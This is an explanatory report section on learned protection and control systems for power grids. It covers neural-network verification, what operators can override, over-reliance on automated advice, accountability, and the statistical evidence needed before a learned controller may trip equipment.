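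Adaptive protection has an advantage where the grid changes often. PAC World's *Adaptive protection system with on line protection security assessment* describes a Siemens system that adjusts settings in real time, because conventional fuses and relays become more likely to operate incorrectly as more small generators are connected. Utilities are also becoming more used to running protection as software. In T&D World's *vPAC utilities explore a software defined approach to modernizing the grid*, engineers from three American utilities discuss testing and deploying protection that no longer depends on special-purpose hardware. Such software can still follow fixed rules, but when one server runs the protection for many lines, those lines share another possible point of failure.

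For short circuits, independent local relays seem a better choice than central software. They act within a few cycles and work without a network, and a defect in one relay usually affects only one line. Central software is more attractive for slower problems that no single relay can recognise, such as the rising voltage on the solar feeder. If a utility lets software block a local relay, the block should expire within seconds unless the software renews it. Otherwise, a server that crashes after sending the block could leave the line without protection.

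### What a proof about a neural network can cover

Testing can find a dangerous input, but it can't show that there are none. Formal verification tries to prove that a network has a certain property for every input in a chosen range. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verification programs, writes the property as

F(x) > 0 for all x in B,

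where x is the list of inputs and B is a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input. For a detector that trips when its score reaches 0.5, F could be 0.5 minus the score, and B could contain every combination of current up to 900 amperes and voltage between 95 and 105 percent of normal. A proof would then guarantee that the detector never trips anywhere in that range.

The program calculates a simple lower bound on F for the whole box, without trying every input. If the bound is above zero, the property is proved. If not, the program splits the box and tries again on the smaller pieces, where the bounds are tighter. Suppose the bound is −0.2 for currents from 0 to 900 amperes. Splitting the range in half might give bounds of 0.3 for the lower half and −0.05 for the upper half. Splitting the upper half again might give 0.1 and 0.02. All three pieces now have positive bounds, which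 proves the property for the whole range.

The program may instead find an input that violates the property. It may also run out of time and return "unknown", as *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains. A utility should treat that answer as a failure to prove safety, even if no test has found a problem.

#### Size and range

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that current verification programs attempt. A well-known set for aircraft collision avoidance uses networks with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The power-grid networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. One image classifier has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, but its problems concern small changes to particular pictures, and some change only one pixel.

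The range of inputs a proof must cover matters as much as the size of the network. Dividing each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle. The neural-network fault detector described earlier has 6,144 inputs, and halving each one would give 2⁶¹⁴⁴ boxes. Good bounds make most of these splits unnecessary, but a proof that covers every possible waveform is still unrealistic. A more practical aim is to prove that measurement errors of up to 1 percent can't change the decision on one recorded fault, and to repeat this for thousands of recordings. Some cases may remain unresolved. In a test with image classifiers, a leading program failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

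The power-grid networks in the competition predict how much each generator should produce for a given load; they don't control breakers. The programs try to prove limits on how far a prediction can violate four requirements: that power balances at each substation, that lines stay within their ratings, and that generator output and voltage stay within bounds. Each problem covers a limited range of loads around a known case, and the programs have an average of 10 minutes to solve it.

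Research on such proofs for grids began with *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019), which calculated which ranges of inputs a neural network would classify as safe or unsafe on grids with up to 162 nodes. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) then found that the worst violations it could not rule out were up to ten times larger than those found by conventional testing. The worst predictions lay at the edges of the training range, and training on a wider range than the network would meet in use reduced the violations.

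*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that exact proofs are typically limited to moderately sized networks and linear constraints, but the equations for voltage and power on a real grid are nonlinear.

#### A correct proof of the wrong property

Suppose engineers in 2003 had proved that a controller on the Sammis–Star line would never trip at normal voltage and currents up to the line's rating. Even if the proof was correct, the controller could still have tripped that August, because the current was higher and the voltage lower than the proof covered.

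The property being proved can also be the wrong one. A proof that a controller always met the 150 percent voltage limit from the earlier load-shedding study would not rule out an overvoltage cascade.

Proving what happens on the grid is harder still, because the proof must also cover the grid's own behaviour. In *Closing the Loop* (2022), the physical model of a planned North Sea wind power hub was too complex for worst-case guarantees across the whole range of inputs. The researchers could verify a network trained on that model, but such a proof carries over any mistake in the training data. It also assumes the measurements are correct, so it does not protect against a sensor that reports a normal current during a fault.

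A smaller gap is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the result in borderline cases. A sensible engineer would leave a margin, for example by proving that F stays above 0.01 instead of just above zero.

It is often easier to prove properties of a simple device placed after the neural network than of the network itself. If a few lines of code reduce any order to disconnect more than 200 megawatts to 200, engineers can verify that limit without analysing the network. The code limits how much load one order can disconnect, but it can't ensure that the network disconnects the right customers.

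## What an operator can and cannot override

Grid operators monitor the network from control rooms and can open or close breakers remotely. They cannot approve a trip that has to happen within a tenth of a second, whether a fixed relay or a learned controller triggers it. They can decide beforehand whether a controller may act and how much it may disconnect, and they decide afterwards when to return the equipment to service.

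### Too slow to approve a trip

A relay and its breaker clear a nearby fault in 50 to 83 milliseconds. A person waiting to press a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second to react. An operator who has to read an alarm, find the line on a screen and judge whether the fault is real needs at least several seconds.

If a utility required an operator to press a button before every trip, even a perfectly alert operator who always pressed it would add 250 milliseconds to the usual 83. The fault would then last 333 milliseconds, or 20 cycles on a 60-hertz grid. In the Texas simulation by McDermott and colleagues, a 25-cycle fault left a generator barely stable, so the button press would use up most of the safety margin without giving the operator time to judge whether to trip. Taking ten seconds to decide would prolong the fault by 600 cycles.

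| What acts | Time available | What the operator can do beforehand | What the operator can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local relay | 50–83 milliseconds | Choose between groups of settings that engineers have approved | Nothing |
| Delayed backup zones | 0.4–1.5 seconds | The same | Nothing useful |
| Remedial action scheme, stability | 83–133 milliseconds at Jim Bridger | Arm the scheme, or reduce the flow so that it has less to do | Nothing |
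| Load shedding on low frequency | At most 150 milliseconds per step in Europe | Check how much load each step would disconnect | Nothing |
| Controlled islanding | Fractions of a second to seconds | Arm the scheme | Nothing useful |
| Remedial action scheme, overheating | Minutes | Arm the scheme and set a cap | Stop or change the sequence |

Checking the load-shedding steps beforehand is becoming more common. EPRI reports that many grid operators used to check the available load shedding once a year or less, but some now show it on control-room screens.

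### Deciding before and after the trip

An operator who expects a storm can arm a learned load-shedding controller, which then disconnects load without further approval. Arming it only when needed limits the time in which it can cause a false trip. If the controller causes one false trip per 1,000 armed hours, it will cause almost nine a year when armed all the time and one every five years when armed for 200 hours a year. The real gain would be smaller, because false trips are more likely in a storm. The controller also can't respond to an unexpected emergency while it is disarmed.

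Operators can also set limits, for example by lowering the load a controller may shed from 200 megawatts to 100 while a hospital in the district is short of backup power. Engineers should fix the range of limits operators can set, because a limit near zero effectively switches the controller off.

Switching off the machine learning is a separate control. CISA and its partners advise companies to agree with their suppliers on the conditions for disabling AI features, and to give the operator that control. Something else, such as fixed settings, has to take over when the machine learning is switched off, or the next fault could last as long as the one in Florida in 2008. An off switch can prevent a second false trip but not the first, which is over before anyone can reach the switch.

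When equipment overheats slowly, an operator can stop a controller partway through its action. Suppose a line is overloaded and the controller plans to shed 250 megawatts of load in five equal steps, two minutes apart. After the second step, a neighbouring grid company offers to reroute some power, and the operator cancels the remaining steps. Customers using 150 megawatts keep their supply. If the controller had shed all 250 megawatts at once, the offer would have come too late to spare them. Designers can give operators time to intervene by dividing an action into steps, provided that the equipment can tolerate the overload for that long.

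The last decision is when to reconnect. Automation usually makes this decision for overhead lines, because most of their faults are temporary. A person normally decides for a transformer, since a fault inside one rarely clears by itself.

### The position that people should have the final say

NERC took the position in 2024 that the operator should have the final input on actions generated by AI. That year, engineers from a US national laboratory and a Texas utility similarly wrote "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI" in *Digital Twin + AI*, a presentation on future control rooms (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024).

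The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is somewhat more flexible. It advises companies to limit how far AI controls industrial equipment without a human in the loop, and to involve operators and engineers especially in critical decisions. One reason is that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But their list of established and potential uses includes small, pre-trained models in local controllers, for tasks such as keeping a process in a known safe state.

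Taken literally, NERC's position rules out any learned controller that trips a breaker on a short circuit. It would also rule out ordinary relays, which have always acted without an operator's agreement. Supporters could reply that an engineer made the relay's decision earlier by choosing its setting, and can calculate what it will do, whereas an engineer who approves a neural network can rely only on tests. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but requiring final input at the moment of the trip does not help people understand the network better before they install it.

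The agencies' advice suits fast protection better because it tells companies to limit AI control rather than forbid it. Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies suggest safety thresholds and readings from other sensors as points at which a person can step in. They also advise keeping a human in the loop because an AI system may respond too slowly for industrial equipment. For a relay, however, latency is a reason against human involvement, because adding a person slows the response further.

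### When manual control was too slow

The Iberian blackout is a strong argument against relying on people. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) explains that Spanish operators connected and disconnected reactors, switched lines and adjusted transformers by hand. At 12:32 they had connected about 58 percent of the country's reactor capacity, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Iberia began to fall out of step about 80 seconds later, before they could connect the rest.

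Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended automatic control of reactors for this reason. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a softer recommendation, under which grid companies would analyse the approaches in detail and consider a common European one where appropriate. EPRI notes that France already switches about half of its equipment of this kind automatically. When a fault lasted seven seconds in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped to prevent a collapse.

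These schemes use fixed rules and local voltage measurements, so they are evidence for automation in general but not for learned controllers. Wrongly switching a reactor is also easier to correct than wrongly disconnecting a district, because customers keep their supply in the meantime.

Reaction time does not explain everything that went wrong, either. In slides for a Cambridge research group, EPRG (2026), Bialek stresses that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. Overvoltage protection had disconnected a large customer or customers around 10:30, two hours before the collapse. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning. One reactor changed state six times in three hours. In one period of ten minutes, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link twice. That is 24 actions,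 or about 12 in the five minutes that a typical analysis program takes to produce its next results. Operators working at that pace can't know the effect of one action before they take the next. (EPRI could not establish which programs the Spanish control room used.)

The operators may also have been unsure whether they were allowed to do more, which would have made any power to override of little use to them. In recordings of calls that morning, they mentioned a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and cited the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to starting others. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they could depart from that order. Endesa supplied the recordings and helped pay for EPRI's review, so the recordings may be one-sided.

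### Operators working with automated advice

Human approval is much more realistic for slow congestion, where lines are heading towards an overload and operators have minutes or hours to act. The Dutch-German grid company TenneT was one of the first to try this with AI in a working control room. Its tool, GridOptions, offers several plans for relieving congestion. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions works only under full human control, so the operator decides which plan to use.

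*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a similar arrangement. A program monitors the grid for overloads and lost lines, searches for ways to reconnect the network and ranks the best ones. The operator tests a suggestion in a simulation, then confirms it or picks another. Suggestions arrive in less than three seconds, leaving most of the available time for the human check. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, note that current tools give only one-way advice, so an operator who doubts a plan cannot discuss it with the program.

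Researchers have barely begun to measure how operators handle wrong advice. Viebahn et al. (2025) evaluated the user experience of GridOptions, but that doesn't show whether operators catch the tool's mistakes. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a more demanding test, designed at PNNL, in which a neural network recommended ways to prevent overloads after the loss of a piece of equipment. The researchers recorded how long the participant took, how many changes they made to the grid and how far the grid still exceeded its limits. A chest sensor tracked heart-rate variability, which falls as mental workload rises. The pilot had only one participant, which is enough to find problems with the interface but not to estimate how often operators would accept a bad recommendation.

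#### Over-reliance

Better numbers come from aviation. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Many of those with the aid also followed wrong advice that the gauges contradicted.

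If grid operators behaved the same way and a tool missed 20 overloads a year, they would overlook about eight of them, compared with fewer than one if they worked without it. Certified operators would probably do better than students, but nobody should count their check as independent of the tool's advice. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject good help, which Wenskovitch and colleagues call disuse, as distinct from misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately.

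#### Alarm overload

A controller can be designed to call for help when it is uncertain, but operators can answer only a limited number of calls. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that included this limit. Each program ran a simulated grid and could warn the operator in advance when its confidence in its actions was low. Each alarm used part of a budget representing the operator's attention, so a program that raised alarms constantly would have no budget left when it needed help. The operator was also simulated, so the results don't show how real people respond.

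False alarms are a bigger problem when emergencies are rare. Suppose a controller evaluates 10,000 situations in a month, of which 10 are dangerous. It raises an alarm in nine of the 10, and also in 1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 100. Only nine of the roughly 109 alarms are real, so an operator who learns to dismiss them will be right about 92 percent of the time. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error, and they advise companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

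#### Loss of skill

If an operator handles 20 overloads a year and a learned controller takes over the 19 easiest, the operator then handles only the hardest one each year. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and to keep the skills they need when the AI fails.

Operator training is uneven. North American operators have to meet a common standard, but EPRI notes that Europe has no collective requirement and that some of its grid companies rely entirely on learning on the job. Many simulators also can't reproduce how a grid with many inverters behaves, so operators who practise on them may be well prepared only for the kind of grid that existed 20 years ago.

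### A healthy transformer goes out of service

In this hypothetical example, two identical transformers supply a city district. Each carries 180 megawatts and is rated for 300. A learned controller can trip either one, and each also has a conventional differential relay. At 14:00 lightning strikes a nearby line. The line's relay clears the fault correctly, but the controller misclassifies the disturbance as a fault inside transformer 1. The times and costs below are invented.

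| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The controller trips transformer 1. Transformer 2 now carries 360 megawatts, 20 percent above its rating, which it can do for half an hour |
| 14:00:05 | Dozens of alarms from the line and the transformer reach the control room |
| 14:01 | The operator sees that only the learned controller ordered the trip |
| 14:02 | The operator stops the controller from tripping transformer 2, which its conventional relay still protects |
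| 14:08 | The operator moves 60 megawatts to a neighbouring substation, which brings transformer 2 down to its rating |
| 14:15 | A protection engineer finds that the currents on the two sides of transformer 1 matched until the trip |
| 14:50 | A crew at the substation finds no gas in the transformer's gas relay, normal pressure and no visible damage |
| 15:05 | The operator energises transformer 1 from one side only |
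| 15:10 | The operator closes the second breaker, and the two transformers share the load again |

#### What the operator must see

At 14:01 the operator needs to know which device ordered the trip, whether any independent relay agreed, and how long transformer 2 can carry the extra load. A message saying only "transformer 1 protection operated" would force the operator to assume a real fault. The screen should also list the other equipment that the same controller can trip. If the company installed a new version of the model in 40 substations the night before, the operator may need to return all 40 to fixed settings. To make such tracing possible, CISA and its partners advise companies to log AI decisions under a separate identity from those of ordinary machines and users.

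The operator blocks the learned controller at 14:02, before anyone knows why it tripped, because a second mistake would black out the whole district. But for the next hour, nothing will detect a fault in transformer 2 that only the controller could have found.

#### Checks before reconnection

At 14:15, the engineer checks the transformer's currents against its voltage ratio. At 180 megawatts, about 260 amperes enter the transformer at 400 kilovolts and about 945 leave at 110 kilovolts, if reactive power is negligible. The currents differ by a factor of 3.64, the same as the voltages. A different factor would suggest that current was leaking inside the transformer, though the engineer would also have to rule out a faulty sensor.

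Matching currents are strong evidence of a false trip but don't prove it. A short circuit between a few turns of one winding may hardly change the currents outside the transformer, so the differential relay can miss it. Detecting such faults might also justify having a learned controller. The crew checks the oil for gas because these faults usually produce it. If any check gives a worrying result, the transformer should stay out of service until the crew has tested its oil and windings, which can take a day or more.

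The operator first energises only one side of the transformer, so that it carries no load if something is still wrong. The lopsided current it draws when switched on might make the learned controller trip again, so the controller's trip order should stay blocked until the current settles.

#### When the override causes the harm

Re-energising a transformer with an internal fault can burst its tank and set the oil on fire, and a large replacement can take years to arrive. An operator who reconnected the transformer at 14:01 would have been right this time, but suppose that 5 percent of the trips ordered by the learned controller alone are responses to real faults, and that the loss from re-energising a faulty transformer would be $10 million. Immediate reconnection then has an expected cost of $500,000. If an hour of checking catches nine out of ten real faults, the expected cost falls to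 $50,000, so the hour is worth $450,000, without counting the risk to anyone standing nearby.

Waiting is also risky, because transformer 2 might fail in the meantime. If a district blackout would cost $4 million, the operator should wait unless waiting raises its probability by more than about 11 percentage points. After 14:08 the increase is probably far smaller. If no neighbouring substation could have taken the 60 megawatts, the operator would have had to choose between disconnecting customers and reconnecting the transformer before the crew arrived.

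Overriding a trip on a street-level line can be even more dangerous. A fallen wire on dry ground may draw so little current that the trip looks false from the control room, and reconnecting the line could start a fire or kill someone.

### Who is accountable

CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for safety, but this does not settle which humans. The answer should depend on what each person knew and could change. (Legal duties may divide the responsibility differently.)

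An operator who accepts a recommendation is accountable for the checks that were possible in the time available. That responsibility is real when the operator has ten minutes, a simulation and a list of alternatives. But approval is a formality when the operator has three seconds and a single button, and the company that designed the procedure should answer for the result. The 2023 assistant leaves the final decision to the operator to preserve accountability, but this only works if the operator has some way to find out that the advice is wrong.

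An operator who rejects good advice should have to explain why, but a reasonable explanation should be enough even if the outcome is bad. If a company investigates every rejection but no acceptances, its operators will learn to accept everything. EPRI describes a similar pressure in market rules, where worries about accountability can make operators follow established procedure when they should intervene.

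When a controller trips within 50 milliseconds, the operator sees the decision only after it takes effect. The engineers who approved the controller and the managers who put it into service are then accountable, much as they are for a relay with a wrong setting. The supplier shares the responsibility if it knew of a defect and did not disclose it. CISA and its partners advise suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can act inappropriately. The operator remains accountable for arming the controller and for what happens after the trip, including a hasty reconnection.

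Even complete records may not settle who was responsible. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel declined to assign liability. People in the control room of Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission grid, had made the switching decisions that morning, but according to Enlit, the company concluded from the panel's report that it "did not fail".

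## The evidence needed before a learned controller may trip equipment

The engineers who approve a learned controller are responsible for trips that happen too fast for an operator to stop, so they need good evidence before they connect it to a breaker. Manufacturers and utilities routinely test and review conventional relays, and this works reasonably well, but much of the process depends on knowing the relay's rule in advance, which is impossible with a model trained on data.

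### How a conventional relay earns trust

The manufacturer begins with type tests, which check a sample of a new relay model against published requirements. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets these out in its 60255 series, which has separate parts for functions such as overcurrent and distance protection. *Protection system tools*, a guide from the test equipment maker Megger, says these parts set minimum requirements, test methods and a common format for results so that buyers can compare relays. The part on distance protection (IEC, 2014) covers functions such as identifying the faulted phase, recognising the direction of a fault and timing delays.

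Such tests can reveal weaknesses. In the master's thesis *Dynamic Testing of Distance Protection according to IEC 60255-121 Standard*, Mahendra found that distortion at seven times the grid frequency delayed one relay's trip by up to 18 milliseconds when the fault was near the end of Zone 1. At the lowest frequency tested, the relay also seemed to respond to faults beyond its zone.

The utility's engineers then calculate settings for the particular line and test them against simulated faults. This takes judgement, and PSRC notes that different engineers can reach different solutions on a complex grid, but a colleague can check the reason for each setting.

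Before the relay enters service, a crew at the substation injects known currents and voltages into it to confirm that it trips at the calculated values and opens the right breaker. This test exposes swapped wires and wrongly entered numbers. After each later trip, engineers compare the recorded waveforms with the settings. The routine still leaves plenty of errors, with a misoperation rate of nearly 6 percent, but engineers can usually trace an error to a setting, a wire or a broken part and correct it.

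### Where the routine breaks down

Suppose engineers set a distance relay to trip at once for any impedance below 24 ohms. They test it at 23 and 25 ohms, and at a few other points to check direction and timing. They don't need to test every value below 23, because the relay compares each of them with the same limit. They can't rely on so few tests for a learned detector with 6,144 inputs. The detector might catch faults at 23 and 12 ohms but miss one at 17 because its training data contained few like it.

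The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI in safety systems, identifies two causes of this problem. Training data take the place of a written specification, so testers have no individual requirements to check. Engineers also can't separate one part of the model's behaviour from the rest, and examples added to correct one error may change unrelated decisions.

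| Step | Conventional relay | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Type test | A few tests confirm a known rule | Each test covers one situation and, less certainly, similar ones |
| Settings study | Engineers calculate each setting | Engineers choose training data and a threshold, but can't calculate the resulting behaviour |
| Commissioning | A crew checks trip values, wiring and breaker | The checks of wiring and breaker still work, but a few injected waveforms reveal little about the model |
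| Review after an event | Engineers usually find and correct the cause | Engineers can reproduce the error, but retraining may create new ones |

### A checklist for studies and a path to operation

*A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf and colleagues, August 2026) states that learned protection has no established basis for testing, auditing or certification. It proposes seven dimensions that every study should specify and applies them to a neural network that identifies the type and position of simulated faults.

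| Dimension | What the researchers specified in their own study |
|---|---|
| Protection objective | Identify the type of fault and its position on the line |
| Physical system | One 90-kilovolt grid, with no harmless switching events |
| Measurements | Synchronised voltages and currents from eight relays |
| Timing | 20-millisecond windows, starting every 5 milliseconds |
| Targets and valid samples | For position, only windows in which the fault begins |
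| Training and validation | All windows from one episode stay in the same set |
| Outputs | Average errors, types of mistake, robustness and computing time |

The number of relays and the measurement window can affect a result as much as the model does. The network's average error in locating a fault was 10.2 percent of the line's length with all eight relays and 22.2 percent with only one. A conventional method that measures from one end of the line had an average error of 156 percent in 20-millisecond windows around the start of the fault, but 10.9 percent once it had 50 milliseconds of settled measurements, so a study could report either figure for the same method.

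Applying the checklist to the researchers' own test also shows that the network's F1 score of 0.991 for fault type assumes another device has already detected the fault. The researchers cut each recording around the fault's known start time, which a relay in service would not have.

The researchers suggest that utilities fix the task and time budget before anyone develops a model, set acceptance criteria for normal, degraded and critical conditions, and keep a record of each version. They call this framework "not yet a deployment certificate". In their earlier review of 119 studies, 52.1 percent did not state the sampling frequency, and only 1.7 percent released code or models. An engineer could not repeat most of that work or rely on it to approve a relay.

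The framework describes what a single study should contain, but a utility also has to decide when to move from studies to operation. In a CIGRE paper on trustworthy AI in power systems, Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) propose first specifying requirements, then developing the system offline, and then operating it online under supervision. The project must meet criteria at the end of each stage before it may continue. Their case study is an AI system that chooses protection settings. Engineers can review those settings before they take effect, but they can't review a trip decision beforehand, so a controller that trips equipment needs more steps between offline development and operation.

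### Five stages of evidence

#### Simulation

A simulator can produce thousands of faults that no utility would stage on a live line, and it records exactly when and where each one began. It can also combine rare problems, such as low voltage, heavy load and a stuck breaker. But it cannot show how the controller responds to events nobody thought to simulate. The international technical report recommends checking the simulator against physical tests. For a grid, engineers could simulate a fault that really happened and compare the simulated waveforms with the recorded ones.

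Even within one simulated grid, error rates can rise on new data. In their November 2026 detector study, Oelhaf and colleagues chose thresholds that allowed false trips in at most 0.1 percent of fault-free windows. On held-out episodes, 17 of 60 test runs exceeded that limit, with rates up to 1.9 times the limit. A utility with a firm limit should therefore choose a threshold that keeps the false-trip rate well below it in development.

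#### Replay of recorded disturbances

Engineers can next run the model on recordings of real disturbances, which contain sensor noise, current transformer saturation and switching operations that simulations often omit. The results are harder to score because nobody knows for certain what happened. The August framework suggests using the conventional relay's trip time when the start of the fault is unknown. But if engineers also use the relay's trips to label whether a fault occurred, they will label any fault it missed as no fault, and count a learned detector's correct detection of that fault as a false trip.

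Substation recorders also usually save data only when something unusual happens, which leaves out most hours of normal operation. And a recording doesn't change in response to the controller's actions. If the learned detector trips 20 milliseconds before the original relay did, the recorded current continues as if the breaker were still closed.

#### Real-time hardware testing

In a hardware test, engineers connect the actual device to a simulator that calculates the grid's behaviour in real time. When the device trips, it opens a simulated breaker, which changes the signals the device receives next. The test reveals delays from filtering, communication and computing, and whether one trip causes another. Because the grid is simulated, the test can't cover kinds of disturbance that the simulator doesn't model.

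#### Shadow operation

The controller then receives live measurements in a substation and records when it would have tripped, but has no connection to the breaker. This is the first stage to include ordinary operating conditions such as heat waves, maintenance, ageing sensors and clock errors, and it gives the best evidence on false trips. Each disagreement with the conventional relay still needs investigation, because the learned detector may have found a real fault that the relay missed. A crew might have to search the line for physical evidence, such as a burnt branch.

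Missed trips are harder to study this way, because faults are rare and the conventional relay usually clears them within 83 milliseconds. If the learned detector has not responded by then, nobody can tell whether it would have responded a moment later.

Shadow operation is also less informative for a controller that takes several actions in a row. Suppose a load-shedding controller issues a command to disconnect 100 megawatts. The load stays connected, so later measurements don't show how the grid would have responded. Engineers can assess the first command, but they need a simulator to assess the ones that follow.

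#### Limited authority

Finally, the utility lets the controller trip equipment where a mistake would do little harm. It might choose a line whose neighbours have plenty of spare capacity, and allow trips only in months of light load. The conventional relay remains connected, and automatic reclosing quickly restores the line after a false trip. The utility can then learn how operators respond to real trips and whether other automation reacts badly to them. It can't learn how the controller behaves on a heavily loaded line in an emergency, because the trial excludes that case. Even ten years of good performance in the trial would therefore not be enough to justify moving the controller to a critical line.

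### How much a perfect record proves

Suppose a controller causes false trips independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability that it causes none in T years is

e^(−λT).

This probability falls to 5 percent when λT = ln 20, or about 3. After T years without a false trip, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore

λ ≈ 3/T.

If the true rate were higher than that, a perfect record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

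The PROTECT-90 dataset, on which the November detectors trained, contains 9,022 one-second episodes, or about 2.5 hours of data. Even a detector with no false trips on it could, at 95% confidence, have a false-trip rate of up to 3/2.5 = 1.2 an hour, or more than 10,000 a year. The actual limit is higher because part of each episode contains a fault, during which a false trip cannot occur.

The neural network in the August framework made three false detections in 117,286 windows before faults. At the same rate, a relay that decides every 5 milliseconds would make about 18 false detections an hour. Oelhaf and colleagues warn against treating these detections as trips, because a real relay would add further logic. However, the dataset is too short to show whether that logic would be good enough.

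To show that a controller causes fewer than one false trip per 100 years, a utility needs 3/0.01 = 300 relay-years without any. (A relay-year is one relay operating for one year.) It could run 100 relays for three years. A single false trip in that time would not prove the controller unacceptable, but it would lengthen the test:

| False trips observed | 95% upper limit on the rate | Relay-years needed to show fewer than one per 100 years |
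|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/T | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/T | 474 |
| 2 | 6.3/T | 630 |

A less ambitious target takes much less time to demonstrate. Ten relay-years without a false trip would show a rate below 0.3 a year, which is about the misoperation rate of the line in the earlier example, whose protection operates five times a year.

The strength of the evidence on missed trips depends on the number of faults tested, not the number of years in service. If each fault has an independent probability q of going undetected, the chance of detecting all n faults is (1 − q)ⁿ. When none are missed, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on q is about 3/n. Showing at that confidence level that a detector misses fewer than one fault in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 faults without a miss, or about 600 years of operation on a line with five faults a year.

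| Evidence, assuming no errors | Upper limit on false trips | Upper limit on missed trips |
|---|---|---|
| PROTECT-90: 2.5 hours and 9,022 simulated faults | 1.2 per hour | 1 in 3,000 faults |
| Shadow operation: 300 relay-years and 1,500 real faults | 1 per 100 years | 1 in 500 faults |

Simulation can therefore provide much more evidence on missed trips than on false trips, if the simulated faults are realistic. A utility needs evidence on both, and more evidence on one can't make up for a lack of evidence on the other.

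These formulas also show why a report of "no false trips" should include the number of tests. A 2025 review by Oelhaf and colleagues describes a learned classifier that Rezaei and co-workers combined with a differential relay for wind farms and tested on real-time hardware. It had no false trips during faults outside its zone or changes in the wind, but the review doesn't give the number of tests. The true false-trip rate could be as high as 10 percent if there were 30 tests, or 0.1 percent if there were 3,000.

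Engineers can shorten the test by counting disturbances instead of years, since false trips tend to happen around disturbances. If a relay experiences ten nearby faults or switching operations a year, 3,000 of them without a false trip would support a limit of one such trip per 100 years. A hardware simulator could run 3,000 disturbances in days. These tests would not reveal a false trip caused by a sensor failing when there is no disturbance.

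#### Why related conditions weaken the result

The formulas assume independent errors, but 100 relays on one grid are exposed to the same weather and emergencies. Suppose a model trips wrongly whenever heavy load coincides with unusually low voltage, much as the Sammis–Star relay did in 2003, and that this happens in one year out of ten. A three-year test has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of containing no such year. The utility would then have 300 relay-years without a false trip and conclude that the rate was below 0.01 a year. The true rate would be 0.1 a year, because all 100 relays would trip together once a decade, when the grid was already under stress.

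Faults from the same storm are related in a milder way, because they occur on similar days under similar load. If n faults come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent faults. With 3,000 faults from 300 storms, ten in each, and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about 1,070. The upper limit on missed trips rises from 0.1 to 0.28 percent. If all faults in a storm have the same outcome, only 300 independent tests remain and the limit is 1 percent.

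Testing a detector on many windows of data does not make up for testing it on few events. Each detector in the November study made 10.4 million test predictions, but they came from three passes through the same 9,022 episodes on one grid. A utility should therefore report how many storms, seasons and grid layouts its evidence covers.

### What functional-safety standards require

Functional safety is the engineering of automatic systems that prevent harm, such as an emergency stop on a machine. Its main general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that has to act more than once a year, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years). By the formula above, demonstrating this through testing alone would take about 340 years without a failure.

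The standard requires developers to calculate the risk of random hardware failures. To control software errors, it requires a strict process of written requirements, reviews and tests traceable to each requirement, rather than centuries of testing. A learned model has no written requirements for its individual decisions, so this process gives less assurance and developers must rely more on statistical evidence.

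IEC 61508 is also an imperfect fit for grids because it generally classes an unnecessary shutdown as a safe failure. That is reasonable for a saw or a chemical reactor, but on a transmission line a false trip may be more dangerous than a missed one, so a utility would have to set separate limits for each. Relay makers normally rely on the IEC 60255 tests instead, but those tests don't cover how to assess a learned model.

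#### The report on AI and its classes

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps fill this gap. It offers guidance rather than requirements, and it classifies AI technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. They can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known when the report came out in 2024. A simple linear model whose coefficients an engineer can explain might belong to Class I. A neural network that detects faults would be in Class II at best.

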